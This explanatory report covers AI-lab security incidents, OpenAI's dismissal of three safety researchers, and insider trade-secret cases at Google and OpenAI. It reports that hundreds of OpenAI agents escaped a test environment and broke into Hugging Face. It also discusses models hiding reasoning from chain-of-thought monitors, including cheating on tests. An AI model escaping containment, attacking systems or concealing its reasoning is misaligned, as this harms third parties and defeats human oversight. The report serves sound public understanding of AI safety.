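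TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* includes Anthropic's reply that it noticed some of the activity itself, cut off access the same day, and lost no source code or weights. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so it benefits from an alarming story, and its founders include Elez, who had published the second xAI key. Neither intrusion seems to have made a codename public, but staff use codenames freely in code and chat messages, so a hostile intruder could have collected many.

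### Telling an exposure from a leak

The press called most of these incidents leaks, including those Anthropic attributed to its own mistakes. Outsiders can't see an employee's intent, but they can examine the kind of evidence available.

An exposure usually leaves material that several people can examine for themselves. Paz and Pauwels found the Mythos draft separately, and thousands of people downloaded the Claude Code files. Readers of the first Q* story, in contrast, had to trust Reuters' judgement of two unnamed sources.

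Accidents also tend to expose irrelevant material, while a leaker is more likely to pick out the document that matters. Someone who wanted to publicize Mythos would have had no reason to include thousands of old logos and a picture about parental leave.

Neither test is conclusive. An insider could make a file public on purpose, or tell a friend where to find one that a colleague exposed by accident. A single screenshot, like the one showing gpt-6.2-astra, is easy to fake. A lab can check its records to see who changed a setting, but the records may not show why they did it, and outsiders rarely see them.

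A lab needs to know which of these happened, because the remedies are different:

| What happened | What would help |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could read a draft page | Keep files private unless someone chooses to publish them, and restrict old versions too |
| A package contained internal files | Check the finished package before release |
| Customers saw a menu of test models | Keep test systems separate from public ones |
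| An employee published an access key | Scan code before it goes online, make keys expire, and send alerts to a security team as well as to the employee |
| An insider talked to a journalist | Tell fewer people, and respond properly when staff raise concerns internally |

When a faulty setting exposes a codename, searching for a culprit may frighten staff without fixing the setting. But checking software packages won't stop an engineer from telling a reporter about a project.

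Arbitrary identifiers would limit the damage in both cases. Codex users could learn much less from the name "oai-2.1" than anyone who found the xAI key could learn from "grok-spacex-2024-11-04".

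## Why did OpenAI dismiss three researchers who dealt with an outside safety group?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI looked for the source of a leak about how its models work, and dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them for pressing it on safety.

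The suspected leak was about model design. None of the published accounts mentions a leaked codename, and the name Astra had been in the press since July. OpenAI has published no evidence against the researchers, so outsiders can't settle who is right. They can still compare the conflicting accounts and judge how much the known facts would prove.

### The researchers' work on readable reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read it and notice, for example, that the first model plans to break into a computer to find the answers to a test. Being able to check a model this way was a side effect, because the written reasoning was meant to make models better at mathematics and programming. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called it a "happy coincidence" in *The signal chats that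 cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That *Wall Street Journal* article from later in October, republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dismissals.

A chain of thought helps a monitor only if the model does its important reasoning there. Models also calculate a great deal internally, in numbers that people can't simply read. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in this hidden form, sometimes called "neuralese", and write down fewer steps. If that made models more capable, a lab that avoided it might fall behind a rival that didn't. The three researchers therefore wanted AI companies to agree on limits.

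Korbak and Balesni had led a paper on the subject in 2025, before they joined OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued that the ability to read models' reasoning was valuable but fragile, and that developers should preserve it. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, Korbak investigated why chains of thought had become harder to monitor in Astra-class models. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what their developers intend. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three were also outspoken. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy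 with much of what OpenAI does" and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models with less readable reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

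Balesni told the *Journal* that he had also shared this proposal with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him. If that is right, OpenAI had approved at least one conversation with Greenblatt, whom its investigators later suspected.

### METR and the Hugging Face inquiry

Greenblatt had another connection with OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

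OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help interpret the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR published its findings in late August.

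The researchers wrote in their letter that the inquiry was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing the relevant policies during it. If OpenAI wrote a rule in September, a message from Korbak in August could not have breached it.

### The report on Astra's architecture

On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information published a story claiming that the model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, but he shared the underlying concern and warned about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. The researchers' letter quotes him describing the monitorability of chains of thought as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

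OpenAI's chief scientist and the researchers the company later dismissed therefore agreed that models' reasoning was getting harder to monitor. They have not publicly agreed on the cause. A new architecture is one possibility, but training a model to reason more briefly might also make its chains of thought less informative, even with the same architecture. The letter refers to "supposed new, less monitorable architectures", which does not confirm the story. Confirming it publicly would itself have disclosed a secret.

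OpenAI's decision to investigate does not show that the story was accurate either, because an article can get a technique wrong and still include something only an insider could have known.

Information like this is awkward for a lab to classify. If outsiders hear that Astra works better by hiding some of its reasoning, rivals learn of a promising direction for research, and safety researchers learn that an important check on the model is getting weaker. An evaluator who asks why a chain of thought has become less readable may be asking about the architecture, even with no interest in copying it. Anthropic later dealt with this by excluding model architectures from the information its staff should share with METR, because of the high risk of leaks.

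### The investigation and the dismissals

Within weeks of the story, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang. OpenAI suspected the three of giving information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of passing the information on, and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him.

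Security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The officers saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to use disappearing messages, which are deleted after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, according to his X post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

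The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. It didn't name them. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, an OpenAI spokesperson said the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The researchers say they didn't give the news to the press.

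On 8 October, the three researchers published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they didn't know who was. They also asked the company to keep its models monitorable, to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI published its reply the next day.

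### What each side says

OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as well as "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It didn't describe this breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private and didn't think a public back-and-forth would resolve anything. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns.

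OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company didn't connect the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers describe much narrower explanations, which they say OpenAI never put in writing. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done wrong or when. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean it thought he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email.

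| Issue | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| The Information's story | Its public statements don't accuse them of being the source. | They weren't the source, and the story damaged their own work on limits across companies. |
| Contact with outsiders | They broke clear policies on sensitive information. | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |
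| Signal | The company hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. | Managers cited disappearing messages as a reason. Korbak calls them "basic security best practice". |
| The executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself. | Wang opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. |
| Views on safety | These played no part. | Korbak and Balesni believe these were the reason. |

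Wang's case is separate from the suspected leak. OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. Nearly a year before her dismissal, when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's emails appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them, so in September she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She says she didn't share its contents.

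In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing" information, and it may have been referring to this. But if the company had no problem with Wang's access, as its spokeswoman told the *Journal*, its complaint must be about something else, perhaps how she used that access or a different alleged violation.

Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters. METR has since hired him, and both METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously. If the information reached a reporter through Greenblatt, an employee must have told him and he must have told the reporter. Everyone OpenAI is known to have suspected denies it. OpenAI would need evidence of both disclosures to show that the story came from one of the researchers.

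OpenAI would need much less to show that someone broke its rules. Permission to talk to an outsider may cover only certain subjects and channels. For example, the company could have allowed Korbak to discuss the agents' logs with Greenblatt but not Astra's design, or to use Slack but not Signal. Korbak's point that "talking to METR was my job" is a good answer to the claim that he shouldn't have been in contact with METR at all, but he could still have shared something he wasn't allowed to share or used a channel he wasn't allowed to use.

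Outsiders cannot assess the claim about a further breach. It might refer to something the letter leaves out, or to a more serious version of something the letter includes. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and its authors say OpenAI never raised this with them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI was referring to the memo.

It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for their views. All three had criticised the direction of AI development, Korbak had argued with colleagues over METR's access, and the researchers say they received no written reasons. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, according to the letter, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them all. Altman had also endorsed the idea of pacing. OpenAI evidently tolerated a good deal of dissent, although it might have been less patient with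 critics who had influence outside the company.

Both explanations could also be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. It would help to know whether other employees talked to outsiders on Signal and kept their jobs. OpenAI probably knows, because it questioned more people than it dismissed.

### Developments since October

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask for the missing details. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. The word "apparent" matters because the researchers deny disclosing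 confidential information to outsiders.

OpenAI has not stopped working with METR, although the letter of 8 October warned that it might use the dismissals as a pretext to do so. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. But the agreements give the assessors less than the employee-like access that Altman promised in September, and all three researchers objected, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

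The effect on other staff is harder to measure. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it encourages debate. Employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to contradict the company in public, so outsiders couldn't conclude much from an absence of complaints.

### How investigators trace a leak

The accounts of this case describe only one tracing method, examining phones. Companies have several others, each with weaknesses that limit how much it can prove.

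An investigator might start by listing everyone who knew the secret. The list is more useful when the same source seems to be behind several leaks. If 30 people knew about one leaked project, 40 knew about another, and only six knew about both, the investigator can concentrate on those six. This fails if different people leaked the projects, or if the leaker learned about a project without being on its list.

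OpenAI may have had trouble drawing up such a list. In November, Reuters reported that five people familiar with the situation said access to information inside the company was too broad. Employees with access to a shared code repository could read technical details of many projects, including some unrelated to their work, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Some research documents were also available on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. It isn't publicly known whether Astra's technique was kept in one of them, so a few dozen people or many hundreds might have been able to leak it.

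Access logs can narrow a list down because they record who opened a file, when, and sometimes whether they copied or printed it. Suppose 12 of the 30 people on the list opened a design document in the two weeks before a story appeared. Most of them probably needed it for work, so the investigator looks for something unusual, such as an engineer who had never opened the project's files before. Companies employ specialists for this. By mid-January 2024, OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" whose duties included analysing "anomalous activities", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. But access logs wouldn't show who heard the design described aloud in a meeting.

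In a canary trap, the company gives each reader a slightly different version of a text, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. With two possible wordings at each of five places in a memo, it can make 32 versions, enough for 30 readers. If a newspaper prints a sentence that contains two of those places, the investigator can rule out about three-quarters of the readers, leaving seven or eight.

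A canary trap requires an exact quotation, which many news stories don't contain. Even a perfect match shows only whose copy got out, and that person may have left it on a desk or forwarded it to a colleague. No published account of the 2026 dismissals mentions a canary trap or an access log, though OpenAI could have used either without saying so.

Messages can provide the most direct evidence, because they may contain the leaked information. A company can usually search its own email and Slack, but it has to ask for access to messages on an employee's own phone. If the messages are gone, the investigator may learn only that two people were in contact. Contact with Greenblatt could be suspicious for an engineer with no reason to know him, but it is very weak evidence against Korbak, whose job would have put them in touch whether or not Korbak leaked anything.

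### How much do disappearing messages prove?

Disappearing messages look suspicious because a leaker has an obvious reason to use them. But plenty of people who haven't leaked anything use them too, and the more common that is, the weaker the messages are as evidence of a leak.

In an invented example, 30 people know a secret and exactly one of them leaks it. An investigator with no evidence yet should give each person a 1 in 30 chance, or 3.3 per cent, of being the leaker. Suppose also that 90 per cent of leakers use disappearing messages, as do 60 per cent of everyone else.

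The investigator now discovers that one of the 30 uses them. The 29 innocent people would include 17.4 users on average, since 29 × 0.6 = 17.4. The leaker adds another 0.9. The chance that this particular user is the leaker is therefore:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 17.4) = 4.9%

The probability of guilt has risen from 3.3 to 4.9 per cent, too little to justify accusing anyone. If only 5 per cent of innocent people use disappearing messages, the expected number of innocent users falls to 1.45, and the chance that a given user is guilty rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1.45), or 38 per cent. That would justify a closer look, though the user would still probably be innocent.

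The number of people who knew the secret also makes a large difference:

| Innocent people who use disappearing messages | If 30 people knew | If 500 people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 38% | 3.5% |

Korbak describes disappearing messages as standard practice throughout Silicon Valley, which would make the top row closest to the truth at OpenAI. He has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible, particularly for the right comparison group, which is other employees who chat to safety researchers on Signal. People who choose an encrypted app are presumably more likely than average to use its privacy settings. OpenAI could have estimated the rate from the phones of other employees it questioned, if it examined them, but it hasn't published a figure.

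The calculation also assumes that the leaker was one of the 30. If there were a 30 per cent chance that the information came from somewhere else, perhaps from someone not on the list, the 38 per cent would fall to 30 and the 4.9 per cent to 3.5.

OpenAI may have had other evidence, which would change how likely an employee was to be the leaker before the disappearing messages were considered. If access logs had already put that chance at 50 per cent, finding disappearing messages would raise it to 60 per cent if 60 per cent of innocent people use them, and to 95 per cent if only 5 per cent do. When the setting is common, finding it adds little with or without other evidence, so the case against the employee would depend almost entirely on the logs.

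None of this applies if OpenAI objected to the use of disappearing messages in itself. A company that lets an employee discuss a sensitive incident with outsiders has good reason to want a record of what they said. Disappearing messages erase that record, including anything that might have cleared the employee. If that was the objection, OpenAI would need to show only that it had a rule against such messages, that the researchers could reasonably have known about the rule, and that it treated other people the same way. Its spokeswoman has said that the company hadn't approved Signal, which doesn't necessarily mean that it had told staff not to use it.

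### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than humans, though Izmailov had since moved to research on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked.

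Aschenbrenner, who went on to write *Lock Down the Labs*, later said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had removed sensitive material first, and that OpenAI's researchers commonly asked outsiders for comments this way.

Aschenbrenner thought the real reason for his dismissal was a different document, a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. In his account, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. Human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before his dismissal, investigators questioned him at length about his views on safety and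 security and about his team's loyalty.

OpenAI treated sharing the document with the three researchers as a leak, and has denied that the security concerns Aschenbrenner raised led to his dismissal. His warning seems to have been real, since Reuters referred to it in its November 2026 report on the company's security, but that doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's. Each man says he removed the secrets from a safety document before giving it to outside researchers, and that this was normal at the time. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for. Outsiders could then question how serious it was to share the document, and thezvi thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse. He suggests this experience may have influenced how the company handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, OpenAI learned that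 outsiders find it harder to criticise a vague accusation, although they also have less reason to believe it.

Two similar cases might suggest that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules to remove critics. They might also have occurred because safety research involves more contact with outsiders than most work at a lab. Even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, safety researchers would probably break them more often than engineers who never need to talk to outsiders.

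Both disputes are partly about who decides when a document is safe to share. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each removed what they considered sensitive, and Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout. If the managers replied in writing, OpenAI should still have a record of what they approved.

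## What have insiders been accused or convicted of stealing or recording?

OpenAI has not published its evidence against Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Criminal cases reveal more, because prosecutors have to describe what they allege happened. The fullest record concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect). Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a meeting room, has not yet stood trial. Prosecutors haven't accused either man of taking model weights, and neither case is about a codename.

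### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. He took information about how those data centres work. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release from the day after the verdict, lists trade secrets about:

- Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics processing units, a more widely used kind of chip
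- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer
- the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines

Nobody could run a Google model with this information, but it could help a company build a supercomputer to train its own models. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

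Published figures for how much Ding took vary. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, which announced the expanded charges of February 2025, put the number above 1,000. After the trial, the department described more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. These figures may all be right, since they count different things. If Infobae's figures are accurate, fewer than one page in a hundred contained a trade secret, so the size of a theft is a poor guide to its importance.

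Ding uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In June 2022, the head of a Beijing technology company offered him an executive job at more than $14,000 a month, according to charging documents cited in CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. By May 2023 he had also founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. The investment firm MiraclePlus bought 7 per cent of it, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024).

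Prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either company. He was more open with investors. A Zhisuan document from November 2023, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, described his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google did not notice the copying for more than 18 months. Ding had permission to use Google's network, and prosecutors said he converted the documents to another format before uploading them. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days so that he appeared to be at work. Mint identifies the colleague as an intern.

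That same week, Google found out that Ding had uploaded some files, and an internal investigator questioned him. Ding allegedly replied that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, as Fortune (2024) reported. Security staff then checked surveillance footage and discovered the badge scans. Google reported him to the FBI, which arrested him in March 2024.

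The dates suggest that the first alert didn't stop him. The badge scans were on 4, 6 and 8 December, so the investigator probably questioned him by about then. According to evidence at trial, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so no earlier than 12 December. Google could not have prevented that download just by cutting off his access to its network, because the files were already in his personal account.

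Prosecutors originally charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets. The expanded indictment divided what he had taken into seven categories and charged him with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each. Theft of trade secrets carries a maximum of ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries a maximum of fifteen and also requires that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

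His lawyers had argued that many of the documents were available to large numbers of Google employees and contractors, and that nobody had shown he made commercial use of them. The jury rejected this defence. The first argument still matters to other labs, because a company that lets thousands of people read a document will find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. At OpenAI, for example, staff have complained that too many people can see technical details.

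In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and kept the seven for theft. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after the main uploads. Chhabria ruled that a rational jury could not have been sure that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Officials had celebrated the verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, so accounts written before August overstate the outcome.

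On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a fine and Google's restitution claim of a little over $189,000. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026).

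At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", although his August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Both descriptions could be fair, because copying files for almost a year is systematic even if the thief has no coherent plan for using them.

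### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the law presumes him innocent. The criminal complaint and press accounts of it give this sequence for 2026:

- 17 August to 16 September: Alfozan used an AI productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, including where executives and outside partners met.
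- 24 to 30 September: someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building, installing and remotely accessing an audio recorder.
- About 28 September: Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room.
- 30 September: OpenAI staff found it, plugged into the television's USB port.
- 5 October: a newly installed camera filmed Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. Security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room, and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder.
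- 9 October: the FBI arrested him.

Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the court documents, gives the dates of the first set of questions. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* has most of the rest.

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Asking where a meeting room is proves little, because many employees do it. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the conference room eight times in September, or nearly a dozen times in another account, but people walk past rooms they aren't allowed to use. The second recorder is harder to explain because it was in a bag with his ID. Some of the prompts referred to the hidden recorder's unique network address, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). That would connect the chatbot account to that recorder,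 although prosecutors would still have to show who typed the prompts.

OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the device came from and who had planted it. The company sells those models, so it benefits from the claim, and it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge how much they helped. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), OpenAI also said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to hide more recorders around the building.

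In the same statement, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken "model weights, source code, or customer data". But staff used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and deals with governments and companies, so someone listening through a microphone could learn algorithmic secrets and release dates without opening any files.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The complaint didn't include whom he meant to give the recordings to, and prosecutors can prove the charge without showing this.

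### What prosecutors added in November

In a filing on 23 November, during the dispute over bail, prosecutors said they had recovered more than 160 hours of audio from Alfozan's personal laptop. The recordings allegedly covered dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also accused him of photographing a confidential document that set out the terms of a deal with another company. Antena 3's Romanian news report, *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, attributes this account to the *Financial Times*.

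If the recorder was in place for only two days, it could have captured at most about 48 hours of sound, and most of the 160 hours must have come from an earlier session or another device. OpenAI found this recorder quickly, but Alfozan's alleged recording may have gone unnoticed for about three weeks.

The filings also describe contacts with the Saudi government. Alfozan allegedly asked Codex repeatedly about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. Officials from the ministry visited OpenAI on 9 September, and prosecutors say Alfozan later looked for internal messages about the meeting. They also say he was in touch with people at the ministry in August and September, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. Alswaha attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September.

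Some of these contacts could be innocent. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and he was well known among people who work with both Silicon Valley and the kingdom. A minister might meet him without recruiting him as a spy. His alleged search for internal messages is more troubling, because hosting a round table doesn't require knowing what OpenAI's staff wrote privately about the ministry. But curiosity could explain that too, and his lawyers say he was an overly inquisitive tinkerer who meant no harm. They also say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

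The two sides also disputed his travel plans. Prosecutors said that he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia on 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby. He was arrested three days before the flight, and his wife and son left without him. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, prosecutors said the Saudi government had originally paid for the wife's and child's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military booked their replacement flight to Qatar. The defence answered that this man was her brother-in-law, that she had left because of a visa problem, and that she planned to return.

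EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, although the defence had offered his assets and backing from the Saudi consulate. A month later, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had worked as an agent of another country, spied for one or taken trade secrets. His lawyers asked again for his release.

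On 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan, after a hearing at which he said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now". The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* lists the terms as a $1 million bond, an ankle monitor, a curfew and a ban on leaving the Northern District of California. Alfozan must pay half the bond, and three friends have guaranteed the rest.

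Prosecutor Nick Parker told the court that day that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 audio files, as The Times of Israel also reports. Dozens were of OpenAI meetings, and the published accounts don't describe the rest. Parker also said Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material. This doesn't necessarily contradict what prosecutors had said a few days earlier, because engineers need confidential documents for their work, and having them isn't the same as stealing them. A court would want to know what the material was and whether he was allowed to keep it there.

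Prosecutors had opposed his release and objected that the defence was treating their investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). They could still bring further charges. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026), but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Three engineers, several employers and a civil suit

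In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers (Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi) for allegedly stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The alleged secrets concerned processor security and cryptography, not AI models. Google's security systems detected the activity, but the alleged thefts continued afterwards.

The sisters both worked at Google before moving to another company, while Khosravi worked at a third. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the sisters sent Google files to channels on a third-party messaging platform, and the defendants later copied secrets to personal devices and to work devices at their other employers. Google noticed Samaneh Ghandali's activity and cut off her access in August 2023.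 She then allegedly signed a sworn statement saying she had not shared Google's confidential information outside the company.

Prosecutors say she and Khosravi still had Google's secrets on their own devices and spent months photographing those secrets on screen, along with material from Khosravi's employer. The night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen. Someone later opened the photographs in Iran on a device associated with her. Google had cut off her access, which could protect the files on its network but not copies that had already left it or secrets at another company.

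The charges include conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The law presumes all three defendants innocent.

Companies can also sue insiders themselves. In August 2025, xAI filed a civil suit in California against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. A civil suit can't lead to a prison sentence, but a company can file one without waiting for a prosecutor and may obtain an order to return or delete files. The company also generally needs to show only that its claims are more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case.

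### How the companies found out

In the three criminal cases, the companies discovered the problem in quite different ways:

| Case | What was taken, or allegedly taken | Channel | Time undetected | How the company found out | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Personal cloud account | More than 18 months from the first upload | An alert about uploads, then news of his investor presentation | Guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft; sentenced to just under a year |
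| Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings and a photograph of deal terms | Hidden recorder and camera | About two days for the recorder found; allegedly about three weeks for the recordings | Staff found the recorder | Pleaded not guilty; trial set for January 2027 |
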